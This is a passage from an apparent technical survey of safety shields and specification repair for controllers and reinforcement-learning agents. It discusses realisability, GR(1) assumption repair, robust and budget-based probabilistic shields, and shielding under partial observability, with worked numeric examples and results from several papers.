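The direct method is to give the formula to an SMT solver that handles quantifiers. It needs no preparation, and a designer can try it even on undecidable theories, such as whole numbers with multiplication. But the solver may never return an answer.

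The other method applies Boolean abstraction, then uses a solver for true-or-false formulas with quantifiers, which always terminates. In the two-step example, this solver returns "the case x < 2, then the case x = 2", and an SMT solver finds a value of x for each case. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that an explanation of a given length exists for the numerical requirement exactly when one exists for its abstraction.

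The comparison used eight industrial specifications, each in two versions, one with an explanation of the required length and one without. For unconditional explanations with k = 100, the true-or-false solver took 8 to 14 seconds, not counting the 3 to 7 seconds needed for the abstraction, and the SMT solver took 11 to 19. With the abstraction time included, the abstraction method was faster in only nine of the 16 cases at k = 100, and slower in all of them at k = 10 and k = 50. A designer who has already used Boolean abstraction for the realisability check doesn't have to repeat it.

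Conditional explanations took far longer. At k = 10, the abstraction method finished all 16 cases, taking 6 to 89 minutes, and the SMT solver finished 11. At k = 20, the abstraction method finished eight and the SMT solver finished three. If a time step lasts 0.2 seconds, 20 steps cover only four seconds of operation, and a rule with a 20-second deadline needs 100 steps.

Conflicts that take many steps to develop are therefore hard to explain this way. An example is the open question of whether Kim and colleagues' robot could ever fill its queue with all 30 possible actions, which would take at least 30 steps.

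### A drone in the wind

In the paper's case study, a simulated drone must reach a goal in a square 21 units wide with four circular danger zones. The drone may spend at most one of any five consecutive steps inside a zone. Wind, which the environment controls, also moves the drone.

The unconditional explanation is a wind that pushes the drone into a zone whatever the drone does. This is plausible under the simulator's default settings, where the drone can move itself by at most 0.5 units per step along each axis and the wind can move it by 0.6. Even at its maximum speed, the drone drifts backwards by 0.1 units per step against a steady wind at full strength.

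In the conditional explanation, the drone recovers from one gust, but then a stronger one hits it from the opposite direction. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that the specification unrealistically lets the wind reverse from one step to the next.

Each explanation suggests an assumption that the designer could add, one about the wind's strength and the other about how fast it can change. The second must be written without comparing consecutive wind speeds, because Boolean abstraction does not accept such comparisons. For example, "After a strong west wind, the next wind is not a strong east wind" is acceptable because each of its comparisons concerns a single step. The case study does not test a repaired specification.

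### Repairs and their costs

The realisability check depends on the rules, the possible inputs and how the machine moves, and a designer can change any of them. The table shows four ways to repair the two-step example.

| Repair | Change | Winning answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken a rule | y may equal x when x ≥ 2 | always 2 | Permits outputs that the designer wanted to forbid |
| Shorten the memory | x < 2 restricts the current y, not the next | 2 if x < 2, otherwise 1 | A low x no longer affects later outputs |
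| Restrict the inputs | x is never 2 | always 2 | No guarantee if x = 2 occurs |
| Change the machine | The motor accepts half steps | always 1.5 | New hardware |

The same repairs are available for Kim and colleagues' robot. Shortening its queue from 100 entries to 13 makes the rules realisable, but the robot can then repeat a 14-step loop without breaking the rule against repetition. The designers could also change the machine by reducing its largest turn. The robot's body would sweep a smaller area, so they could lower the distances at which they forbid turning. The robot could then turn in tighter spaces, but it would need more steps to turn around. More laser beams would allow narrower safety margins but would require a better sensor.

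Restricting the inputs is often the easiest repair in theory. *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) observes that many specifications are unrealisable only because they give the environment unlimited power over the inputs. The paper considers only input sequences that eventually repeat and have a bounded description. It also looks for controllers that satisfy the specification for a certain proportion of inputs, which is a weaker guarantee than a shield normally gives.

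Excluding any input from the proof means assuming that it will never occur while the machine is running. If the proof depends on x never being 2, the designer needs either a physical reason why x cannot be 2, or a monitor that detects when it is and a plan for responding.

### Assumptions that make the check too easy

*GR(1)*, short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1", is a part of LTL designed for requirements with assumptions. Its formulas have the form

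(θₑ ∧ G ρₑ ∧ GF Jₑ) → (θₛ ∧ G ρₛ ∧ GF Jₛ).

The left side contains the assumptions about the environment, and the right side contains the guarantees that the controller must provide. On each side, θ is a condition on the initial state, ρ is a rule relating each step to the next, and J is a condition that must keep recurring forever (there may be several). GF means "always eventually". Synthesis for GR(1) takes only polynomial time.

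An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so a requirement of this form can be realisable for the wrong reason.

The assumptions may contradict each other. For example, one engineer might assume that x is at least 3, while another, working on a different rule, assumes that x is at most 1. No input satisfies both, so the check returns "realisable" whatever the guarantees are. On the real machine, every reading violates an assumption, so the proof never applies. Testing the assumptions alone for satisfiability would catch this mistake.

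That test does not help if the controller can break an assumption itself. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, discuss a bus arbiter that must eventually grant every request, never grant the bus to two clients at once, and grant nothing while the bus is locked. The specification originally assumes that the bus is never locked. Once a lock occurs, they suggest replacing this assumption with "the bus is never locked while a client has a grant", and say that the specification then stays realisable with all its guarantees.

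But suppose the bus is locked from the start and stays locked, and a client requests it. The arbiter can respond only by granting the locked bus, which breaks a guarantee. The same grant also makes the assumption false, so the implication is true and, on that reading, the arbiter satisfies the specification despite breaking the guarantee.

*Strict realisability*, which Georgescu and colleagues define in the same paper, closes this loophole. It requires the controller to obey its step-by-step rules at the current step if the environment has obeyed its own at every earlier step. Granting the locked bus then counts as a violation, because no assumption had failed before it. The arbiter has no other way to answer the request, so their suggestion is unrealisable under this definition. Another of their suggestions, that the bus always eventually unlocks, works because the arbiter can wait for the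 bus to unlock and serve the clients in turn.

A designer can check directly for assumptions that the controller could break. Whenever the inputs have obeyed the assumptions so far, no move available to the controller should make the assumptions fail.

### Repairing a specification during operation

Even a reasonable assumption can prove false after deployment. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that rewrites the specification when this happens. Its main example is a mine pump that must run after the water is high and stay off after methane appears, because pumping then could cause an explosion. The initial specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together.

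The repair works as follows:

1. A checker compares what happens with the assumptions. If it detects a violation, it pauses the agent.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumptions until they allow the observed events.
3. A synthesis tool checks whether the guarantees are still realisable. If they are, it builds a new shield.
4. If not, the tool produces a strategy with which the environment can force a violation. The learning program uses it to weaken the guarantees, and repeats this until they are realisable.

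For the mine pump, the repair removes the false assumption. The two guarantees conflict without that assumption, so the repair also weakens the first guarantee to "after high water without methane, the pump must run".

The checker cannot detect every failed assumption. In an extended version of the example, the controller must ensure that high water always eventually clears, which no controller can guarantee if methane can persist for ever. The designers therefore assume that there will always be another two consecutive steps without methane. No finite observation can disprove this assumption, so the checker can only warn that a methane-free period is overdue.

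The paper proves that the new specification allows the observed events, is realisable, and has assumptions and guarantees no stronger than the old ones. It also concludes that the current state always lies in the new winning region, but this does not follow, because the proof assumes that the run followed the new shield from the start, when it followed the old one. For example, if the first evidence that the road can be slippery comes when the braking car is at d = 6, v = 4, the car may need 9 units to stop but has only 6, and no new shield can change that.

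### Results in the mine and in Seaquest

For the mine, the experimenters trained ten neural networks per method under the original assumption and then tested them in conditions that violated it. The table shows the percentage of test runs that obeyed the repaired rules throughout, and the average reward. Rewards are negative because they consist of penalties for electricity, switching and high water.

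| Controller | Runs without a violation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Network without a shield | 0% | −672 |
| Network with the original shield | 0% | −747 |
| Two constrained training methods | 1% | −780 and −691 |
| Fixed controller from the repaired rules | 100% | −1,018 |
| Network with the adaptive shield | 100% | −765 |

The original shield let the network's action pass whenever its rules conflicted. Conflicts occurred in only about 1% of steps, but every run violated the methane rule at least once. The adaptive shield prevented these violations with little loss of reward, and it still let the network save money in ways that the fixed controller did not.

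The second test used *Seaquest*, the submarine game from the experiments of 2017. The specification assumed that oxygen falls by one unit per step, but in the test it fell by two once it reached 48. In a published example, the repair dropped the failed assumption and then gave up the goals of rescuing divers at the two deepest of four levels. It kept the rule that oxygen must never run out. No test run met this rule with the original shield, but all of them did with the adaptive shield and with a shield built in advance from the repaired specification. These two shields earned average rewards of 59 and 76, but the rewards varied too much to show which shield did better. Constrained training also kept the submarine safe, but earned only 20 to 22.

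The test gave the submarine just enough time to surface. From the greatest depth, surfacing takes 23 steps, and 48 units of oxygen last 24 steps at the faster rate. If the leak had started at 40 units, a submarine at the bottom would have run out of oxygen before surfacing, however quick the repair. The simulator can also stop while the agent pauses, but a real mine would keep flooding. The paper gives no repair times but describes the loop between the learning program and the synthesis tool as a possible bottleneck.

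### Which guarantee to give up

Weakening either the pumping rule or the methane rule makes the specification realisable. Choosing to weaken the pumping rule requires knowing that methane explodes, which cannot be derived from logic alone. Georgescu and colleagues therefore keep both candidate repairs and leave the decision to somebody who understands the mine.

They also found that the earlier repair method can discard too much. For the arbiter, it deleted both the assumption that the bus is never locked and the rule against granting a locked bus. Their new method compares many possible repairs, including ones that weaken "always" to "always eventually". Among repairs that keep the same guarantees, they prefer the one that weakens the assumptions least, because a single violation is weak evidence that the environment is very different from the one assumed. In their case studies, they found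 repairs that kept every original guarantee, but the safety of these repairs depends on whether the new assumptions are true.

Researchers have also adapted GR(1) repair to robots. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) lets a repair change assumptions about what a robot's skills achieve, but not "hard" assumptions. *INPROVF* (2025) uses large language models to repair robot controllers after violations. GR(1) requires a finite abstraction, and according to the adaptive shield paper, systems with complex continuous dynamics may not have a clean one.

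## When the dynamics are estimated from data or the state is partly hidden (2025 to 2026)

Another way to repair an unrealisable requirement is to allow a small probability of breaking it. Suppose a robot's only route crosses a wet patch of floor, where it sometimes slides into a wall. The requirement "never hit a wall" is unrealisable, however rarely the robot slides. Whether the robot can meet "hit a wall in at most 5% of runs" depends on how often it slides, which engineers usually have to estimate from data.

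The offline result therefore weakens from "the shielded system never violates the requirement" to "it violates the requirement with probability at most p". Engineers can claim this bound only with some confidence c, because their data may be unrepresentative.

### Risk and confidence

If the risk p is 5%, up to 5 in 100 of the robot's runs may end in a collision, even with a perfect model. The confidence c concerns the data. If c is 95%, engineers who collect data and build a shield in this way get a valid bound at least 95% of the time. In the other cases, an unlucky sample makes the floor look less slippery than it is, and the robot may collide far more often than the bound allows.

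For a single run, the two numbers give a total collision probability of at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.75%. If a fleet of 1,000 robots uses the same shield, engineers should expect at most 50 collisions per 1,000 runs when the bound is valid, but an invalid bound affects every robot. More data can raise the confidence or tighten the bound, but it does not reduce the collision risk caused by the slippery floor.

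If the engineers drive the robot across the wet patch 100 times and it slides twice, the estimated probability of sliding is 2%. But a robot that slides in 6% of crossings would also slide no more than twice in about 6% of such 100-crossing tests. The table gives Clopper–Pearson intervals, a standard way to show which probabilities are compatible with a count.

| Crossings | Slides | Estimate | 95% interval for this probability alone | Upper limit if 1,000 intervals must all hold |
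|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2% | 0.2% to 7.0% | 14.5% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 1.2% to 3.1% | 4.4% |

The last column matters because a model usually contains many unknown probabilities, and the overall bound is valid only if every interval contains the true value. The simplest solution is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the intervals. With 1,000 intervals, each may have only a 0.005% chance of being wrong, so each has to be wider. The engineers can show that the robot meets the 5% limit after 1,000 crossings, but not after 100.

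### A worst case over all plausible probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds a shield from such intervals. The offline phase has four steps:

1. A simulator runs every action in every state many times and counts the outcomes.
2. The counts give an interval for each transition probability. The result is a *robust Markov decision process*, a game in which the agent chooses actions and an adversary chooses any probabilities within the intervals.
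3. The algorithm combines this model with the automaton for the requirement, as in a safety game.
4. For each combined state s, it computes an upper bound β(s) on the probability of a violation.

The bound has to be 1 in every state that violates the requirement. In every other state it has to satisfy

β(s) ≥ min over actions a of (max over plausible probabilities of the expected β at the next state).

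The minimum is taken over actions because the agent can choose the safest one, and the maximum over transition probabilities because the true ones may be the worst in the intervals. If β meets these conditions and its value in the initial state is at most p, a shield exists. This calculation serves the same purpose as the deletion algorithm, but it gives each state a probability instead of a yes or no.

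A failed check is harder to interpret than an "unrealisable" verdict from Boolean abstraction, because the requirement may be impossible to meet or the engineers may have too little data. For example, if the wet patch is the robot's only route, the check fails after 100 crossings because the bound is 14.5%, but succeeds after 1,000.

Data alone also cannot show that an event is impossible. If a robot crosses a bridge 1,000 times without falling, its probability of falling may still be as high as 0.37%. The paper proposes that engineers either supply the list of possible transitions or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of 1%, the 1,000 safe crossings would rule out falls at the chosen confidence.

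### Spending the risk online

The shield starts each run with a *violation budget* of p. Before each step, the agent chooses an action, or a random choice between actions, and also assigns a budget to every possible next state. The shield permits the choice if two conditions hold:

- No next state s′ receives less than β(s′).
- The expected next budget, under the worst plausible probabilities, is at most the current budget.

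Suppose the robot has a budget of 5%, faces several wet patches in a row, and can take a dry detour around any of them. Crossing the first patch leads to a collision with probability up to 4.4%. A collision is a violation, so it needs a budget of 1. The budget b after a successful crossing must satisfy 0.044 × 1 + 0.956 × b ≤ 0.05, which gives b ≤ 0.63%.

This 0.63% is not enough for a second crossing, which would need 4.4%. But the robot may cross the second patch with a probability of up to 0.63/4.4, or about 14%, and take the detour otherwise. At that maximum probability, its total risk in the worst case is exactly 5%. The shields in earlier sections permitted or forbade individual actions, whereas this one also permits or forbids ways of randomising between them.

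### Why a non-blocking shield is realisable

The paper calls a shield "realisable" if an agent that has obeyed it up to any time t can always keep obeying it, whatever plausible probabilities the adversary picks from then on.

This definition is awkward to check directly because it covers entire futures. The non-blocking condition described earlier concerns only one step at a time. The paper defines D as the set of situations (system state plus shield state) in which the shield permits at least one choice. The condition requires that the initial situation is in D and that every permitted choice leads back into D with probability 1 under all plausible transition probabilities.

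This makes a shield realisable. By induction, an agent that has obeyed the shield so far is still in D. It can then pick any permitted choice, which keeps it in D, and repeat this forever.

The budget shield is non-blocking because it requires a budget of at least β(s) in every state s. The agent can always take the safest action and give each next state s′ a budget of β(s′). By the definition of β, the expected next budget is at most β(s), so the shield permits this choice.

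A realisable shield is not necessarily safe. A shield that permits everything is also non-blocking, so the paper has to prove safety separately.

### What soundness and optimality assume

The shield is *sound*, meaning that every policy that obeys it violates the requirement with probability at most p for all plausible transition probabilities. The theorem assumes a safety requirement, an initial bound β of at most p, and a finite abstraction of the environment. The abstraction may ignore details such as the reward, but the states it merges must allow the same actions and have the same safety-relevant transition probabilities. The bound p holds in the real environment if the intervals contain the true transition probabilities, and the confidence c is the probability that they do.

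The shield is also close to *optimal*, which means that it rules out hardly any reward that a safe policy could earn. If β is the exact worst-case risk, the loss is zero. Otherwise the loss is at most 2Bε, where B is the largest total reward in absolute value and

ε = e / (e + p − β(initial state)),

with e the largest error in β. Suppose e is 0.001 and p is 5%. If the initial risk is 1%, the loss is at most 5% of B. If it is 4.4%, the limit rises to 29%, so an inexact calculation costs more when the requirement is only just achievable. These limits compare the shield with policies that are safe for all plausible probabilities. Against policies that are safe for the true ones, there is a further loss, which shrinks as the data improve.

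The optimality theorem needs two extra assumptions. The initial bound must be strictly below p, and the abstraction must not hide any randomness, so that each sequence of abstract states corresponds to only one sequence of real states. One of the paper's test environments, a video stream, breaks the second assumption because its abstraction omits the buffer level, which changes at random. The safety guarantee still applies there, but the optimality theorem does not.

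### Where point estimates failed

The paper tests its shields on two versions each of three simulated tasks:

- **Streaming:** keep a video buffer from running empty without using the fast connection too often, or without letting a danger level rise too high.
- **Grid world:** reach coloured regions and avoid bombs. In the stricter version, an agent that touches a bomb must reach a medic within ten steps and stay for another step, with a probability of at least 99%.
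- **Pac-Man:** collect coins and avoid a ghost. The 28 free cells allow 2²⁸ arrangements of coins, but the coins do not affect safety, so the abstraction needs only 4,624 states.

The overall confidence was 95%, and the simulator supplied between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. The robust shields met the required probability in every task where the algorithm could build them. Shields built from few samples were conservative and led to less reward, and for a slippery version of Pac-Man the algorithm could not build a shield from the smallest samples. With more samples, the rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities.

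The comparison shield used the same kind of budget but treated each estimated probability as exact. It often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples it frequently violated the probability requirement, for example in Pac-Man. Sampling error explains this, because an algorithm that looks for the most rewarding permitted behaviour will use any action whose estimated risk is too low.

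Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the main evidence that the robust shields meet their limits is the proof. The method also needs a simulator that can start in any state. Taking 20,000 samples in each of Pac-Man's 4,624 abstract states would require 92 million transitions for every action, which is possible in software but not on a physical robot.

### Small risks that add up over a run

Many probabilistic shields, such as Könighofer and colleagues' online shield, judge each decision separately. Suppose a shield allows any action that adds at most 5 percentage points of risk. It will let a robot cross one wet patch after another, each with a 4.4% risk of hitting a wall. After ten patches, the probability that the robot has hit a wall is 36%.

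In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) examined which shields guarantee a probabilistic safety bound over the whole run when the true probabilities are known. They proved that for any bound strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can both guarantee the bound in every environment and leave every safe policy unchanged.

The proof uses a small example. A robot enters one of two rooms, each with probability 50%. Each room offers a safe action and a dangerous one that always causes failure, and the failure probability may be at most 50%. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one of the rooms is therefore safe, while a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the robot is in room 1 and the policy proposes the dangerous action, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in room 2. If the shield blocks the action,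 it may interfere with a safe policy. If it allows the dangerous action in both rooms, it also allows the policy that always fails.

This does not contradict the optimality of the budget shield, because that shield receives more information. The agent has to divide its budget between the two rooms before it enters either, and a policy trained without a shield does not supply such a division. Even in the experiments with robust shields, the software chose the budgets with a simple rule that spreads the spare risk evenly, which is more cautious than the theorem requires.

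Heck and colleagues describe several shields that work without this information. An *optimistic* shield assumes the policy would have acted as safely as possible on the paths not taken. It never changes a safe policy, but in the example it allows the dangerous action in both rooms. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour on those paths. It stays within the limit but blocks the action in both rooms, and in tests it was about as restrictive as a shield that allows no risk.

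The better compromise is a *saturated* shield, which meets the limit and cannot allow any further policy without breaking it. In the example, it could allow the dangerous action in room 1 and block it in room 2. Heck and colleagues approach such a shield by starting with one that allows only the safest actions, then going through a log of the agent's past decisions. They allow each logged decision if the worst policy the shield would then permit still meets the limit. The order matters because early additions can use up the risk that later ones would need.

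The table shows results for agents that ignored safety, with a limit of 20%. Each cell gives the percentage of runs that failed and the percentage of the agent's decisions that the shield allowed.

| Task | No shield | No added risk | Fixed margin per decision | Built during use | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5 / 100 | 0 / 2 | 12.5 / 74 | 12.5 / 94 | 12.5 / 97 |
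| Power management | 47.9 / 100 | 0 / 77 | 47.9 / about 100 | 6.2 / 87 | 9.7 / 91 |
| Drone, small map | 24.0 / 100 | 0 / 21 | 24.0 / about 100 | 16.0 / 54 | 20.0 / 66 |
| Drone, large map | 91.2 / 100 | 0 / 16 | 13.9 / 92 | 19.7 / 73 | 20.0 / 74 |

The fixed margin violated the limit in two tasks. On the large drone map, it stayed within the limit and allowed more decisions than the new shields, but its construction did not guarantee this. The new shields used up to about 430 megabytes of memory because they store many past decisions, but they still answered at least 700 queries per second.

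A shield built during use may change only between runs. If it changed at every step in the two-room example, it would allow the dangerous action when the robot entered room 1, because that would keep the total risk at 50%. In a run that led to room 2, it would allow the dangerous action there for the same reason. Each version of the shield would be safe on its own, but the robot would fail in every run.

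### Growing and certifying a set of continuous states

The methods so far need a finite model. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to continuous states. They look for an *(N, ε)-probabilistic controlled invariant set*, which means that from every state in the set, some policy keeps the system in the set for N steps with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

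Samples from one continuous state are useful for another only if the two behave similarly. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore assume a *linear* model:

P(next state in A | x, u) = φ₁(x, u)·ν₁(A) + … + φ_d(x, u)·ν_d(A).

The engineers choose the functions φ, called features, and the data have to determine the unknown quantities ν. The motion does not have to be linear, but the features must express its probabilities exactly.

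Under this assumption, linear regression can estimate the probability of staying in a given set. The algorithm works backwards from step N, and at each step it subtracts a margin from the estimate, which is larger where there are fewer data. It then removes from the set any state whose lowest plausible probability of staying is below 1 − ε, and repeats this with the smaller set until no more states are removed.

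The surviving set is only a candidate, because the search tried many sets on the same data and this one may look safe by chance. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore grow the set on one dataset and certify it on a second, independent one, using a single test and no further search. At 95% confidence, a set without the required property passes the test at most 5% of the time.

Even at 95% confidence, most of the accepted sets can be invalid. If the search proposes 90 bad sets and 10 good ones, four or five bad sets pass by chance, while a very strict test may accept only two of the good ones. Each later update of the shield also needs fresh data for its test. After ten updates, each tested at 95% confidence, the probability of having accepted at least one bad set may be as high as 40%.

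The guarantee also covers only N steps. With N = 1 and ε = 1%, the guaranteed probability of staying in the set for 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The algorithm evaluates the set on a grid and subtracts a further allowance for the distance between grid points. This allowance is the number of features times their maximum rate of change times the grid spacing. In the paper's experiment, which has 108 features, the allowance exceeds 1, so the theorem would not certify any state on that grid. The experiment also used a hand-tuned confidence margin. It therefore shows how the shield behaves but does not test the certificate.

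The experiment used a version of *MountainCar* with limits on the car's position and speed. In this task, a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to climb out. Two learning algorithms each trained 30 times with the shield and 30 times without it.

| Algorithm | Shield | Runs without any violation | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (neural network) | no | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
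| DQN (neural network) | yes | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA (linear) | no | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA (linear) | yes | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

According to Hashimoto and colleagues, SARSA has a lower success rate because the shield is conservative near the limits and the car needs a lot of speed to leave the valley.

### Learning the probabilities while the agent acts

A robot without a good simulator has to collect its data in the real environment, where exploration can cause accidents. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) studies a shield for cases where the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Every 1,000 training episodes, the software re-estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience and computes a new shield.

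When there is little data, the intervals are wide, and the shield has to choose which value in them to use. Suppose an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A *robust* shield uses the 30% and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the 10% and allows it. If a robust shield blocks an action for lack of data, the agent can't collect that data by trying it, so the shield may block it forever.

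Brorholt and colleagues break this circle by letting the agent ignore the shield when it explores. In 5% of steps, it picks a random action from all those available, including forbidden ones, which means about five unshielded actions in a 100-step episode. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows those that are nearly as safe as the safest one. The method therefore gives no guarantee during training, and its value depends on how many accidents it prevents in practice.

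In most of the five test environments, the agent with the changing shield committed about as many violations during training as an agent with a shield computed from the true probabilities. The unshielded agent generally committed more. But safety and reward often conflicted. In the *gravity* environment, a spacecraft earns rewards for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without being dragged into it. The table shows how the final policy's results, averaged over 100 repetitions, changed with the number of steps the shield looked ahead.

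| Steps ahead | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.6 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.2 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.4 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.5% |

With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent reached a reward of 19.9, and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. When the probabilities were unknown, its reward was less than half that at a similar level of safety.

In another environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a small risk at each of its 100 steps. Shields with a lookahead of up to 75 steps let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, the agent always took the safe road.

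A cautious shield did not always give a safer policy. In a collision-avoidance task for aircraft, 8.3% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe, above the 5% limit. The agent had found an imperfect route early in training, and the shield kept it on that route because plentiful data made the route look safer than unexplored alternatives. More frequent updates made this worse. With an update every 250 episodes, 12.9% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 7.0% with an update every 2,000. In the gravity environment, frequent updates eliminated unsafe episodes, but the average reward fell below zero.

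### When the sensors do not show the whole state

All these shields need to know which state the system is in. If the sensors do not reveal this, the shield can keep a list of every state that is consistent with the observations and actions so far. This list is the *belief support*. After an action a and a new observation z, the shield updates the list B to

B′ = { s′ : some state s in B can lead to s′ under action a, and s′ can produce observation z }.

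Suppose a robot moves along a row of numbered cells and cannot see its position. Each move to the right takes it one cell forward, or two if it slips. There is a hole in cell 6. Starting from cell 1, the robot may be in cell 2 or 3 after one move, and in cell 3, 4 or 5 after two. The shield now forbids another move to the right, because the robot could fall into the hole from cell 4 or 5. If the robot then sees a marker that is visible only in cell 3, it must be in that cell, so the shield allows the move.

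The shield treats the belief supports as the states of a game and keeps the agent inside the winning region. The update uses only the list of possible transitions and observations, so engineers need not estimate probabilities, and the shield can guarantee that the robot never reaches the hole. Ignoring probabilities also makes the shield cautious. If the robot slips in 10% of moves, it is in cell 3 after two moves with a probability of 81%, and the shield forbids a third move even though the probability that it would take the robot into the hole is less than 3%.

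The lists must also describe the sensors correctly. For the laser robot that hit obstacles between its beams, this approach would treat each gap as possibly occupied until other readings showed it was empty. That would prevent those collisions but allow the robot fewer actions.

The main obstacle is the number of belief supports. A system with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 of them, so an 8-by-8 grid has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, reduce this number by dividing the system into parts and computing a smaller shield for each. A quarter of the grid has 16 cells and would have 65,535 belief supports on its own, but each part must also include the neighbouring cells that the robot can enter from it, which raises the number. Without those cells, a shield could allow a move that leads into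 a dangerous state just across the border.

In each part's model, a robot that crosses the border stays where it is. The method then passes the belief support from one shield to the next and checks that the robot enters each new part in a winning belief support. It can build the shields in parallel. Instead of dividing the problem geographically, a designer could separate fuel management from collision avoidance.

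Carr and colleagues report that their method keeps agents safe in environments about 100 times larger than other model-based methods can handle. The shielded agents also needed fewer training episodes than unshielded ones, especially in tasks where rewards are rare. The gain in size depends on how well the system divides into parts. If the robot's possible positions often spread over several parts, more information has to pass between the separate shields.
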